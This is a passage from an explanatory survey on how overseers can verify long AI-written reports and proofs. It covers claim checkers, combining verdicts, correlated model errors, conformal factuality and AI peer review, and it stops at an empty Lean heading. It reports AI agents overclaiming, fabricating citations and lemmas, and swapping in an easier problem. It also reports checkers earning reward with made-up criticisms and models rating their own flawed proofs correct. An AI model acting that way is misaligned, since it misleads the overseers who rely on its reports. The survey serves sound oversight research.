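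Other faults are more common than fabrication. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) examined the work of eight models on 100 research tasks, and recorded overclaiming 625 times and fabricated methods or citations 312 times. Looking up references catches only some of the 312, because they include fabricated methods. Fabrication was also the less common fault in Alfaqeeh and colleagues' sample, where only 6 of the 53 unsupported numbers had no source in the agents' files.

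A checker also has to look up the evidence for a claim. *DeepResearch RewardBench* (2026) describes a report that had no reference list but mentioned a power saving of 60.82% and a 2025 paper in *Nature Communications*. A Gemini model acting as judge noted that the citations might be fictional, but still rewarded the report for being specific. In another case, two judges called a film's true box-office figure fabricated because they mistook the Chinese unit *yi*, a hundred million, for a billion.

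When a report cites real sources, someone has to read them to check that it describes them correctly. *Language Models Make New Research Sound Old* (2026) gave six AI systems real papers and asked whether earlier research had already covered certain questions. In 38 answers, a system described one of the papers as a near match for the question. Independent checks rejected 26 of these descriptions. A catalogue search would have caught none of them, because the papers all exist. When the systems themselves were asked to check the descriptions, they rejected 21 of the 26, along with 3 of the 12 correct ones.

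## How should verdicts on many claims be combined into one on the whole report?

After a checker has judged all 300 claims in the bridge report, the overseer still needs one verdict on the whole report. One false claim is enough to fail the report, so the natural rule is to reject it if the checker rejects any claim. This rule works with a perfect checker, but real checkers sometimes reject true claims, so nearly every long report would fail, including those with no errors.

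### Rejecting a report for one alarm

Suppose all 300 claims in a report are true and the checker wrongly rejects 5% of true claims, each independently of the others. It will raise about 15 false alarms on average. The report passes only if there are none, which has a probability of 0.95³⁰⁰, or about one in five million. A rejection therefore gives the overseer almost no information, because even a report with no false claims would almost certainly be rejected. The best checker in DeepFact's tests had a higher error rate than this, rejecting 8% of supported claims.

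For 95% of clean reports to pass, the false-alarm rate *f* must satisfy (1 − *f*)³⁰⁰ = 0.95, which makes *f* 0.017%, or one true claim in about 5,850. An overseer can lower *f* by requiring stronger evidence to reject a claim, but the checker will then accept more false claims. The table shows this trade-off for a hypothetical checker that gives each claim a suspicion score. The scores of true and false claims follow two bell curves of equal width, spaced so that the checker catches 80% of false claims when it rejects 5% of true ones.

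| False-alarm rate per claim | False alarms in a clean report | Clean reports that pass | False claims caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 15 | almost none | 80% |
| 1% | 3 | 5% | 56% |
| 0.1% | 0.3 | 74% | 27% |
| 0.017% | 0.05 | 95% | 14% |

To pass clean reports reliably, this checker has to miss six out of seven false claims.

The overseer could instead reject the report only if there are 22 or more alarms. At the 5% setting, this rejects about 5% of clean reports and about 88% of reports with 15 false claims. But it rejects only 7% of reports with a single false claim, because that claim adds at most one alarm to the usual 15.

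### Examining only the alarms

The alarms are more useful as a list of claims to check again. A specialist examines only the claims that the first checker rejected, and the report fails if the specialist also rejects any of them. This leaves the specialist about 15 claims to examine instead of 300.

Suppose the specialist wrongly rejects 1% of true claims and catches 95% of false ones. If the two checkers make their mistakes independently, both reject a given true claim only 0.05% of the time, so 86% of clean reports pass. Both reject a given false claim 76% of the time. The first checker alone, adjusted to the same false-alarm rate, would catch it 21% of the time.

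The specialist never sees the false claims that the first checker accepts, so the first checker should reject claims readily. In the bell-curve example, raising the first checker's false-alarm rate to 20% raises its catch rate to 95%, and the two stages together then catch 90%. The specialist then has about 60 claims to examine, which takes 25 hours at the 25 minutes per claim that DeepFact's experts needed. Examining 15 claims would take about 6 hours, and examining all 300 would take 125. The specialist also needs a lower false-alarm rate, because at 1% only 55% of clean reports would pass.

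The calculation overstates how many clean reports pass if the same sentences mislead both checkers. If the specialist wrongly confirms 10% of the first checker's false alarms instead of 1%, the share of clean reports that pass falls from 86% to 22%. The specialist should look at different evidence where possible, such as the original inspection record instead of the web page the first checker read.

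### Repeating the check

Running the same model several times on each claim is cheaper than hiring a specialist, but the overseer then needs a rule for combining the verdicts. The table shows how several rules would perform if the repeated checks were independent, each with a 5% false-alarm rate and an 80% catch rate.

| Reject a claim if | True claims rejected | False claims caught | Clean 300-claim reports that pass |
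|---|---|---|---|
| the only check rejects it | 5% | 80% | almost none |
| any of three checks rejects it | 14% | 99% | almost none |
| at least two of three reject it | 0.7% | 90% | 11% |
| all three reject it | 0.01% | 51% | 96% |
| at least four of seven reject it | 0.02% | 97% | 94% |

The last row would nearly solve the problem, but only if the checks' errors are independent. An 80% catch rate can mean that the model has an 80% chance of catching each false claim on each check, or that it always catches the same 80% of false claims and always misses the rest. In the second case, seven checks catch no more than one does. Repeating the check also doesn't remove false alarms that the model raises every time.

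Real models have many such fixed mistakes. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) studied 265,000 answers, 50 for each case. In one set of results on difficult science questions, the 50 answers strongly agreed in most cases, and the agreed answer was wrong in 48% of these. Asking a model repeatedly removes its random slips, but an overseer cannot treat agreement among its answers as confirmation.

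### How much a panel of models adds

Using different models should help if they make different mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues tested this on more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time if they had chosen at random. More accurate models shared more errors, even when they came from different companies.

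The effect on a panel is easiest to see with two checkers. If they miss shares *m*₁ and *m*₂ of the false claims, and ρ is the correlation between their misses, then

P(both miss a false claim) = *m*₁*m*₂ + ρ√(*m*₁(1 − *m*₁)*m*₂(1 − *m*₂))

*Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) uses this formula to study pairs of models that judge the same claims. In one comparison of the models' answers, the average correlation was 0.25. If two checkers each miss 20% of false claims, they both miss 4% of false claims when their misses are independent, and 8% when the correlation is 0.25.

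Correlation between the checkers' errors does more harm when the errors are false alarms. Suppose the overseer rejects a claim only if both checkers do, and each wrongly rejects 5% of true claims. If their false alarms are independent, both checkers reject 0.25% of true claims, and 47% of clean 300-claim reports pass. If the false alarms instead have a correlation of 0.25, both reject 1.4% of true claims, and only about 1% of clean reports pass.

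Choosing models from different developers did little to help, and mattered less than how accurate the two checkers were. Gorbett and colleagues also trained simple classifiers to judge claims from the models' internal activity. With one type of classifier, the correlation fell from 0.36 for models of the same family to 0.26 for models of different families, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, that share rose slightly.

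For larger panels, Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, calculates how many independent votes would be worth as much as *k* correlated ones:

effective votes = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)φ)

Here φ is the average correlation between two judges' errors. Kohli had nine models from seven families decide whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. For these models φ was 0.391, so together they were worth 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2 votes. Adding more models with the same φ could never raise the total above 2.6. Li, Yu and Li (2026) also found, in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, that 32 models were worth only about two votes.

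The nine models' majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single model. On two similar tasks, the best model beat the majority vote by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points. Even when all nine models agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time. Some of these errors may be defensible readings, because the answer key was the majority opinion of 100 people, who often disagreed.

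Models also share errors on questions with objectively correct answers. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) gave 67 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, 330 mathematics problems. All 67 failed the same 17 problems, or 5.2%, more than twice the share predicted from the correlations between pairs of models. No vote among these models could have produced the right answer to those 17. Judging a large panel of checkers by how often pairs of them fail together can therefore understate the risk that all of them fail.

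People seem to share fewer errors than models do. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of three leading models, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. By Kohli's formula, three models with that correlation count as 1.2 independent votes, while three people with a correlation of 0.2 count as 2.1.

A panel of models may be more useful for choosing which claims a person should examine than for voting on them. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of legal questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. But at least one of the 15 was right on 98.4%, so a person who examined every disagreement would have a chance to correct most of the majority's errors, although 15 models will disagree about many claims. Disagreement between only two checkers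 reveals a smaller share of the errors. In Gorbett and colleagues' tests of the classifiers, it exposed about two-fifths of the more accurate one's errors.

Claims that every checker accepts still need some attention. Gorbett and colleagues trained a program to rank claims that two classifiers had both accepted. Depending on the dataset, between 31% and 48% of the claims in the top tenth of its ranking were false, compared with 5% to 18% of claims picked at random. The ranking was much less accurate on unfamiliar kinds of data. A classifier trained to tell true claims from false ones did better than this program, so an overseer with money for another checker should probably spend it on a more accurate one.

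### Deleting claims until the rest are probably true

All these methods pass or reject whole reports, which is wasteful when most reports contain an error. *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (Kotte, 2026) gives a formula for the minimum share of reports that an overseer must withhold. If a share μ of reports contain a false claim, and at most a share α of those that pass may contain one, the minimum is (μ − α)/(1 − α). If each claim independently has a 1% chance of being false, about 95% of 300-claim reports contain a false claim. To cut that share to 5% among the reports that pass, the overseer has to withhold about 95% of all reports, however good the checker is.

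An alternative is to remove the doubtful claims and keep the rest. Mohri and Hashimoto (2024), in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, introduced a way to do this with a chosen probability that every remaining claim is true. They call it conformal factuality, after conformal prediction, a statistical technique for attaching guarantees to the output of any model. For bridge reports and a 90% target, it would work like this:

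1. An AI system writes 50 reports, and experts label every claim as true or false.
2. A scoring method rates the confidence in each claim. One of Mohri and Hashimoto's methods had GPT-4 answer the same question five more times and counted how many answers contained the claim.
3. For each of the 50 reports, the overseer finds the lowest safe threshold, meaning the lowest score at which deleting everything below it leaves only true claims. This is just above the score of the highest-scoring false claim.
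4. The overseer sorts the 50 thresholds from lowest to highest and picks the 46th.
5. When a new report arrives, a program deletes every claim that scores below the chosen threshold and joins the others into a text.

The new report also has a lowest safe threshold, which the overseer doesn't know. If the report comes from the same source as the other 50, its threshold is equally likely to take any of the 51 places in the combined order. The chance that it is no higher than the chosen one is therefore at least 46/51, or 90.2%. With *n* labelled reports and an accepted failure rate of α, the overseer picks the threshold in place (*n* + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. A 99% target needs at least 99 labelled reports. With fewer, the required place is past the end of the list, and the only safe choice is to delete everything.

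The guarantee holds even if the confidence scores are poor, but some false claims then score high, and removing them means deleting many true claims too. For biographies written by GPT-4, Mohri and Hashimoto raised the share of texts without a false claim from roughly 25% to 80% by deleting about half of the claims. For mathematics problems, deleting about 10% of the claims raised the share by about 15 percentage points.

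The method must delete a larger share of the true claims when a report is long, because a long report has more chances to contain a false claim with a high score. In the bell-curve example, with 300 claims and independent errors in 1% of them, a 90% target requires deleting about 25% of the true claims, a 95% target 36%, and a 99% target 59%.

### What the guarantee leaves open

The 90% is an average over many reports and many possible sets of labelled examples, so the true figure for a particular set can be lower. In Mohri and Hashimoto's experiments, the measured share of texts without a false claim typically varied by about nine percentage points between random splits of the data.

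The guarantee also doesn't apply separately to reports that pass without any deletions. If one report in ten passes this way, every one of those could contain a false claim without violating a 90% guarantee. So an overseer cannot assume that a report with no deletions has a 90% chance of being free of false claims.

The assumption most likely to fail is that the new report resembles the labelled ones. In *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) set the threshold with claims from GPT-4 and then applied it to texts by a smaller model, Qwen3-4B. The share of texts without a false claim could fall below the target, especially in mathematics. That share fell sharply when they replaced some true claims with plausible false ones. Adding enough false claims of the same kind to the labelled examples restored the guarantee but left many more texts empty,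 and these count as successes because they contain no false claims.

An overseer would have the same problem after every update to the AI system that writes the reports, because the old labels would describe the mistakes of a system no longer in use.

The labels also have to be right. Mohri and Hashimoto labelled the claims themselves because they had found many errors in earlier labels by paid crowd workers. *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Improving Factuality of Generations by Large Language Models* (2026) uses GPT-4o to label claims, which is much cheaper, but the guarantee is then only that GPT-4o would accept the remaining claims.

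### Keeping more of the text

*Large language model validity via enhanced conformal prediction methods* (Cherian, Gibbs and Candès, 2024) addresses two weaknesses of the original method, which deletes many true claims and can do poorly on some kinds of question even when its average result is good. The new version improves the confidence score and lets the threshold vary with the features of each question and answer.

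Noh, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-LLM Adaptive Conformal Inference for Reliable LLM Responses*, went further with a method called MACI, which combines confidence scores from three models and sets a separate threshold for each group of questions. It also multiplies the scores of the claims it keeps, so the threshold depends on how likely those claims are to all be true, not only on the most convincing false one. The table shows the share of claims each method kept. On average, all three methods came within two percentage points of their targets.

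| Method | Medical answers, 80% target | Medical answers, 90% | Medical answers, 95% | Biographies, 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mohri and Hashimoto | 6% | 2% | 1% | 1% |
| Cherian and colleagues | 56% | 31% | 18% | 11% |
| Noh and colleagues (MACI) | 71% | 50% | 30% | 25% |

The original method kept far more text in its inventors' tests, so these figures depend heavily on the texts and the scores. Still, the comparison suggests that better scores and separate thresholds can prevent a lot of text from being deleted. It also shows that combining models can be worthwhile when they provide scores for calibration instead of votes. With a 95% target, MACI still deletes 70% of the claims in a medical answer.

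Separate thresholds also make the guarantee more reliable for difficult questions. With an 80% target, the original method left only true claims in 84% of the medical answers with a low risk of false claims, but in only 73% of those with a high risk. MACI achieved 79% and 80%, respectively. But when Noh and colleagues set the thresholds on easy questions and tested them on hard ones, the results for the three risk groups fell to between 65% and 77%. Giving more weight to the labelled examples that resembled the new questions raised the low-risk result from 68% to 76% and the medium-risk result from 65% to 84%, but the high-risk result fell from 77% to 75%.

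Deletion can also break an argument. If the program removes the depth of the girders from the bridge report, the calculation of their strength loses its basis, even if every remaining sentence is true. *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality* (2025) therefore extends the method to require that each remaining step of an argument also be supported by what comes before it.

*Conformal Language Modeling via Posterior Sampling* (Emmenegger, Olausson and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that favours whole drafts in which the product of the claims' scores is above a calibrated threshold, instead of deleting individual claims. It can also decline to answer. On biographies and mathematics problems, it gave more useful answers than deletion did for the same target. A 300-claim report would be a harder test. If one draft in twenty has no false claims, the system has to write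 about twenty drafts to get one, and the scores have to be accurate enough to distinguish it from the other nineteen.

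## How well do models find the flaw in a long proof or paper?

A wrong repainting date does little damage to the rest of the bridge report, but an error in a mathematical proof can invalidate the later steps that depend on it. If step 12 of a 40-step proof is wrong, the theorem may be left unproved even if steps 13 to 40 contain no mistakes of their own. Mathematicians also write most proofs in ordinary language mixed with formulas and leave out whatever they expect readers to fill in, so a checker has to decide whether a competent reader could close each gap.

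The damage a bad step does depends on which step it is. In *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification*, Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues (2026) collected notes in which mathematicians corrected their own papers. One author fixed a miscalculation in a lemma, and the main results still held. Others found that their proof of a lemma was wrong and no longer knew whether their main result was true. If a checker reports only that a proof is wrong, the author can't tell from the report which situation applies.

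### Rejecting a solution and naming its error

*FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) scored models separately on recognising that a solution is flawed and on naming the error that experts had identified. The separate scores are needed because a model that rejects every solution catches all the flawed ones without finding any errors. The paper tested eight models from 2024 and 2025 on long solutions to problems in several fields. The table shows the best result by any model. The F1 score runs from 0 to 1 and is high only if a model accepts most correct solutions and few flawed ones.

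| Material | Correct or flawed, best model (F1) | Error named, best model | Error named, human experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers to medical exam questions | 0.94 | 80% | 34% |
| Single sentences about surgery | 0.94 | 82% | 85% |
| Graduate-level science solutions | 0.80 | 69% | not tested |
| Arguments about whether code works | 0.97 | 77% | 60% |
| Arguments about code with the right verdict but wrong reasons | not tested | 40% | 26% |

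The last row is the most worrying for an overseer. Both models and programmers often overlooked faulty reasoning when the argument reached the right verdict. Being able to recognise that a solution is flawed also doesn't guarantee being able to identify the flaw. GPT-4o recognised flawed science solutions about as well as Claude Opus 4 did, but was worse at naming what was wrong with them.

The human scores are a modest standard. The medical one comes from a single clinician, and the questions were so hard that the clinicians who annotated them agreed with the official answers only 51% to 59% of the time. For the science solutions, the researchers gave the model o3 both the correct and the flawed solution and asked it to find the first error. Its answer matched the experts' 79% of the time, so the first error is not always clear even with the correct solution for comparison.

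The flaws also have different origins. GPT-4 made the medical errors on its own. For the science solutions, Recchia and colleagues had GPT-4 draft deceptive arguments, and specialists then revised most of them to fool a non-specialist with internet access.

### Where research proofs go wrong

In the First Proof project, mathematicians posed ten unpublished questions from their own research and examined the proofs that AI systems produced. Banerjee and Bhattacharjee (2026), in *Failure Modes of Large Language Models on Research-Level Mathematics*, sorted the errors the mathematicians described into four groups:

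- **Invented citations.** Several proofs relied on lemmas that do not exist.
- **Unproved premises.** One proof asserted that two probability measures were equivalent and called this "a fundamental result in constructive field theory". It is false, and the rest of the proof followed correctly from it.
- **A changed problem.** One model replaced the polynomials in the question with better-known relatives and solved that problem instead.
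- **Pieces that may not fit together.** One proof showed how to smooth a surface near each of its corners, but never checked that the adjustments agreed where the neighbourhoods overlapped.

Banerjee and Bhattacharjee then examined eight new proofs by Gemini 2.5 Flash, a weaker model than those in the project. They confirmed no invented citations, but every proof depended on an unproved premise. Looking up references would have caught none of these premises. They also built a tool that searches for phrases such as "well-known" and "standard argument" and asks a model whether the claim needs a proof. The tool exposed an unproved premise in four of the proofs. The other four applied a real theorem or formula where it doesn't hold, without using any such phrase.

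### Writing out every step

Sun (2026), in *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification*, tries to catch such premises by making the checker fill in the missing detail. A model works through the proof as follows:

1. It splits the proof into single deductions and marks each one "open".
2. It writes out each deduction at greater length, listing separately what comes from the proof itself, what comes from outside literature and which routine rules it uses.
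3. It marks a step "verified" only if the longer argument is complete and every outside theorem has a proof or a precise source and applies to the case at hand.
4. It marks a step "flawed" only if it can produce a definite error, such as a false statement. It then looks at the step again, in case the problem is only an unstated convention.
5. It accepts the proof if every step is verified. It rejects the proof after a confirmed flaw, or after five attempts in a row without progress.

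Sun tested this agent on 21 AI-written proofs for First Proof questions. Experts had judged 11 of the proofs sound and 10 flawed. A flawed proof counted as caught only if the checker also located a faulty step. The simpler checkers used GPT-5.4 or Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The figures are averages over three trials.

| Checker | Sound proofs passed (of 11) | Flawed proofs caught (of 10) | Correct verdicts (of 21) |
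|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, whole proof | 8.3 | 7.7 | 16 |
| Codex, whole proof | 7.3 | 8 | 15.3 |
| Codex, sentence by sentence | 9 | 9 | 18 |
| Sun's agent | 8 | 10 | 18 |

All three simpler checkers repeatedly accepted one flawed proof that presented incorrect mathematics in a rigorous-looking form. Sun's agent caught it, but judged no more proofs correctly overall than plain sentence-by-sentence reading did, because it caught one more flawed proof and rejected one more sound one. That is worthwhile for someone looking for any error. The agent caught all ten flawed proofs, but its true miss rate could still be as high as 26%.

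Gemini 3.1 Pro's result casts doubt on the test. The model judged all 21 proofs correctly after a simple request to find flaws or gaps, but Sun suspects that its training data included public discussion of these proofs. Sun discarded other checkers' runs when the logs showed that the checker had come across First Proof material, but cannot rule out that these checkers had learned about it in training.

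The three sound proofs that the agent rejected each relied on an unstated assumption, so the rejections are not clear-cut mistakes. One proof treated a certain group as linear, which specialists do by convention but the general definition does not guarantee. The other two divided by numbers that experts had assumed were positive but that could be zero under the conditions stated in the problem. A specialist could safely accept such a proof, but a reader who wants to reuse the result elsewhere needs to know about the assumption.

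### Dividing a proof into self-contained parts

A computer can check every step of a proof written in a formal language such as Lean, but translating research mathematics into such a language can take experts months or years. Barkallah and colleagues propose a halfway form called pseudo-formalization. A model rewrites the proof as a set of modules in ordinary language. Each module states its premises, its conclusion, the argument connecting them, and any other modules it uses. Modules must not depend on each other in a circle. The model then checks each module separately, assuming that any modules cited in it are correct. In a further request, the model sorts the objections by how serious they are. The procedure can run several times, and the proof fails if any run finds a serious error.

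Their example is a flawed solution to a problem from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad. An earlier result established that a certain set cannot contain both a number *d* and its negative, −*d*. A later lemma used this as if it meant that all the non-zero numbers in the set have the same sign. The set {1, −2} meets the first condition but not the second. In a long proof the two statements may be pages apart, but the module puts them next to each other, and the checker detected the mismatch.

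The method's benefit varied with the material. On 200 AI-written solutions to competition problems, it found about 90% of the faulty steps over eight runs. The same model, GPT-5.4 mini, found about as many when asked to check the original text, but the method flagged 28% fewer correct steps.

Errors in research papers were much harder to find. Barkallah and colleagues collected 100 mathematics papers with 109 errors that the authors had later corrected. Pseudo-formalization found more of these errors than the direct check did, but even after eight runs each missed roughly 40%. Both also flagged several other places per paper. Some of these flags may be right, because the 109 errors include only those that the authors noticed and disclosed. But the scoring is generous, because a checker gets credit for pointing to the right lemma even if its objection is wrong.

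A third test counted an error as found only if the model identified both where it was and what was wrong. It used 16 First Proof solutions in which expert referees had described 24 errors. With GPT-5.5, a single run of the new method found 66% of the errors, compared with 54% for the direct check, and about three-quarters of the flags were right in both cases. With further runs, the new method found 71%. Barkallah and colleagues kept only solutions on which all the referees agreed, so the test largely leaves out the disputed cases that caused problems for Sun's agent. Only three of the 16 proofs were sound, which is too few to show how often the method would reject a correct one.

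### Why checkers accept flawed proofs

In *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?*, Naik, Shabadi and colleagues (2026) compared two leading models with four smaller ones on olympiad solutions that experts had marked. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of correct proofs accepted and the share of incorrect proofs rejected, so a checker that accepts everything scores 50%. Scores ranged from 76.6% for Qwen3.5-35B to 87.7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

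Nearly all of the gap between the smaller and leading models came from flawed proofs, which the smaller models accepted more often, by 13 percentage points on average. They rejected correct proofs about as often as the leading models did. They were also more likely to change their verdict when asked again.

Naik and colleagues read the mistaken approvals and found two common patterns. Sometimes the checker repeated the faulty reasoning and approved it. Other times it supplied a missing argument and treated it as part of the proof. One of their prompts makes use of the second pattern by telling the model to repair the proof, and to reject the proof if the repair is more than trivial.

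An automated search produced 12 prompts of this kind. The small model GPT-OSS-120B found 137 of 140 errors with at least one of them, and 108 with the strictest prompt alone. However, the search tuned the prompts on these same 140 errors. GPT-5 Mini wrote the descriptions of the errors, and the researchers checked 15 of those descriptions. With some of the prompts, the model also rejected as many as 37% of correct proofs. For grading, Naik and colleagues therefore use a different set of 12 prompts and accept a proof if the model approves it with at least eight of them. On one collection, this raised Qwen3.5-35B's balanced accuracy from 75.5% to 85.2%.

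A prompt that demanded strict step-by-step evaluation did not help on its own, because it made most models reject many correct proofs as well as nearly all the flawed ones. Naik and colleagues suggest that a checker focusing on one step may miss a later passage that resolves the apparent problem.

Deciding how serious an error is seems to be harder still. For *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026) took correct solutions to the six problems of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad and planted errors that should lower the mark by a certain number of points. This gave 48 solutions, each with a mark from 0 to 7. They used quadratic weighted kappa to measure agreement. It is 1 for identical marks and 0 for agreement no better than chance, and it penalises large differences more than small ones.

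Two experts reached 0.76. Models stayed below 0.70 when given a reference solution and a marking scheme, and reached at most 0.53 without them. Someone checking new research has to work without them, because nobody has written a marking scheme for an unproved theorem.

Ospanov and colleagues improved the marks with a method called MABGrader. A model first writes a justification for each of the eight possible marks. In each later round, it picks one of these and rates how fair it is. The program picks the mark *g* with the highest value of

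average rating of *g* + *c*√(2 ln *t* / *N*)

where *t* is the round, *N* is how often the model has already rated *g*, and *c* sets how much weight to give to marks with few ratings. This concentrates the effort on marks that look plausible or have had little attention. For Gemini 3 Pro, agreement with the experts rose to 0.63, from at most 0.50 with earlier methods. DeepSeek-V4-Flash stayed at 0.66. The method needs a reference solution and a marking scheme, so it does not help with new research either.

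### Training a checker and a checker of its criticisms

These studies give instructions to existing models. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained a model specifically to check proofs, as Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) describe in *DeepSeekMath-V2*. Experts scored a collection of AI-written proofs: 1 for a complete proof, 0.5 for one with minor errors and 0 for a fundamentally flawed one. The checker had to list the problems in each proof and predict the score. If the experts' score was *s* and the checker's was *s*′, its reward was

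1 − |*s*′ − *s*|

The checker could earn this reward in full by giving a flawed proof the right score, even if it justified the score with a made-up problem. Such a checker would do well at the first task in FindTheFlaws and badly at the second.

Shao and colleagues closed the loophole with a second checker, called a meta-verifier. Experts scored the first checker's criticisms, and the researchers trained the meta-verifier to predict these scores by judging whether the reported problems exist and justify the verdict. They then multiplied the first checker's reward by the meta-verifier's score, so a right verdict with a worthless criticism earned nothing. The average quality of the criticisms, as scored by the meta-verifier, rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the verdicts remained as accurate as before. Some of the gain may come from the first checker learning what the meta-verifier scores highly.

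The two checkers then began labelling new proofs. The first produced several analyses of each proof, and the second reviewed every analysis that reported a problem. If the second checker confirmed enough of the analyses that gave the lowest score, the proof received that score. If it confirmed none of the reported problems, the proof received a 1. The researchers discarded the remaining proofs or passed them to experts. In the last two rounds of training, this procedure replaced human labelling entirely, and Shao and colleagues report that its labels agreed well with expert judgment.

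They also found that a model asked to write a proof and assess it in the same answer tended to rate the proof correct, even when the separate checker easily found flaws. They therefore based 24% of the reward for writing proofs on honest self-assessment. The finished model solved five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. Its proofs of the competition problems it fully solved had passed all 64 of its own checks, and when it didn't fully solve a problem, it usually identified the real flaw in its proof.

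### Is step-by-step checking worth the cost?

Checking every step uses a lot of computing time that could instead go into solving the problem again. *When Is Proof-Step Verification Worth Its Cost?* (Gupta, Slivinski and colleagues, 2026) compares these two uses. The paper's system rewrites an answer as a chain of small, justified steps, has models judge the steps, and then either certifies the answer or declines to.

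Gupta and colleagues ran the step-checking system three times on 100 graduate-level science questions. The model's first answers were right 56% of the time and certified answers 88% of the time, but the system certified only 35% of attempts. Checking produced about as much text as eight or nine new answers. When the researchers instead collected eight answers per question and kept only those with enough agreement, 83% were right at the same 35% coverage. The difference is 4.8 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −8.2 to 18.5, so the experiment does not show that step checking was better.

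A refusal to certify was also weak evidence of an error. In one diagnostic run, 88 questions went through the whole process, and 52 were refused without any judge seeing the reasoning, because the model had failed to put the answer into the required form.

Certification also did not guarantee sound reasoning. Another model, working without the answer key, reviewed the 105 certified chains of steps and rejected the reasoning in 25 that had reached the right final answer. Some of these rejections may be false alarms, since no person checked them and the model saw a shortened version of each chain.

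These were short questions with answers that a program could compare. A research proof has no final answer to vote on, so solving the problem repeatedly can't replace checking the proof.

### Errors planted in published papers

Outside mathematics, a paper's argument also depends on measurements, statistics and other people's findings. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026), Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues planted 357 errors in 15 astrophysics papers and 15 machine learning papers. The errors ranged from subtle, such as a changed decimal, to blatant, such as percentages that add up to more than 100. The table shows how many astrophysics errors some of the AI reviewers caught. Skepthical, the team's own system, fetches the cited papers, checks formulas with algebra software and runs code to test numbers.

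| Reviewer | Citations | Numbers | Mathematics | Other | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, one-sentence request | 4% | 13% | 2% | 27% | 12% |
| GPT-5.5, one-sentence request | 22% | 80% | 74% | 67% | 61% |
| GPT-5.5, detailed instructions | 18% | 80% | 76% | 73% | 61% |
| Claude Code, detailed instructions | 27% | 91% | 71% | 56% | 61% |
| Skepthical | 47% | 80% | 74% | 82% | 71% |

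Misdescribed citations were the hardest errors to catch. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, could have downloaded the cited papers but never did, whereas Skepthical is required to download them. This made no clear difference on the machine-learning papers, probably because the models already knew much of that literature. GPT-5.5 with detailed instructions caught 81% of all errors in those papers, and Skepthical caught 77%.

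Zubeldia and colleagues also ran the reviewers on unaltered copies of the papers. For most systems, fewer than 10% of the flags were clearly false. But among the stronger systems, 30% of flags about mathematics were false in astrophysics and 67% in machine learning, compared with 3% of flags about general problems. A panel of models made most of these judgments, and a person checked the scoring of planted errors for only one paper.

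Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The first set was too easy, so Litvak made it harder by deleting information as well as inserting mistakes. GPT-5.5 found the most errors, 71, and all the systems together found 93. The seven they missed were all deletions. One removed the statement that the researchers had reported every measure they took. Without that statement, readers cannot rule out that the researchers reported only the measures that gave the result they wanted, but no system pointed this out.

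GPT-5.5 found 71 errors but made 512 comments, or about 51 per paper. Litvak did not check how many of the other comments were justified. The computing cost was about four cents per planted error, which is negligible compared with the time a person would need to read the comments.

### Errors that authors made themselves

Some tests use real errors instead of planted ones. In *Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool*, Jayaram, Tyler and colleagues (2026) used 26 mathematics and computer science papers containing 29 errors that had led to corrections or retractions. Their tool, PAT, divides a paper by theme and gives more computing time to the difficult parts. Separate agents check each part with access to the whole paper, and a final agent combines their reports and searches the web to remove invented objections.

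PAT found 26 of the 29 errors, while a single request to the same model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, found 16. In one paper, the model accepted a false claim about linear maps when given a single request, while PAT constructed a counterexample that invalidated the main theorem. All 26 papers contained a known error, so the test does not show how PAT performs on sound papers. The corrections were public, which may have helped either method.

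PAT found 90% of these errors, whereas the best reviewers of altered papers found between 71% and 81%. The natural errors may have been easier to find, because a test can include only those that somebody has already found. An error that led to a retraction was serious enough for a reader to notice, while some of the planted errors were as small as a typo. Tests of natural errors therefore leave out the ones nobody has found, which are the ones an overseer most needs a checker to catch.

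Jayaram and colleagues also offered PAT to authors before they submitted papers to two conferences, STOC (theoretical computer science) and ICML (machine learning). Among those who answered a survey, 12% at STOC and 35% at ICML said it had found a significant error in their theory that took more than an hour to fix. Only 56% of the STOC respondents and 65% of the ICML respondents found the feedback mostly or entirely factual, so they needed to dismiss bad objections, which they knew their papers well enough to do.

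A reader without that knowledge would have more trouble with a checker that reports errors too readily. *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?* (2026) had three openly available models judge whether articles from eight journals contained "clear errors". Gemma 3 27B reported such errors in almost every article, and GPT-OSS 120B did so in more than 90% of the articles from six of the journals.

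## What does a computer-checked proof settle?

Experts and models both overlook flaws in proofs written in ordinary language. If somebody writes the proof in a formal language instead, a program called a proof assistant can check every step, however long the proof is. The proof assistant mathematicians use most is Lean. But a proof assistant checks only the formal text, so somebody still has to confirm that the formal statement means the same as the theorem.

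### A short proof in Lean

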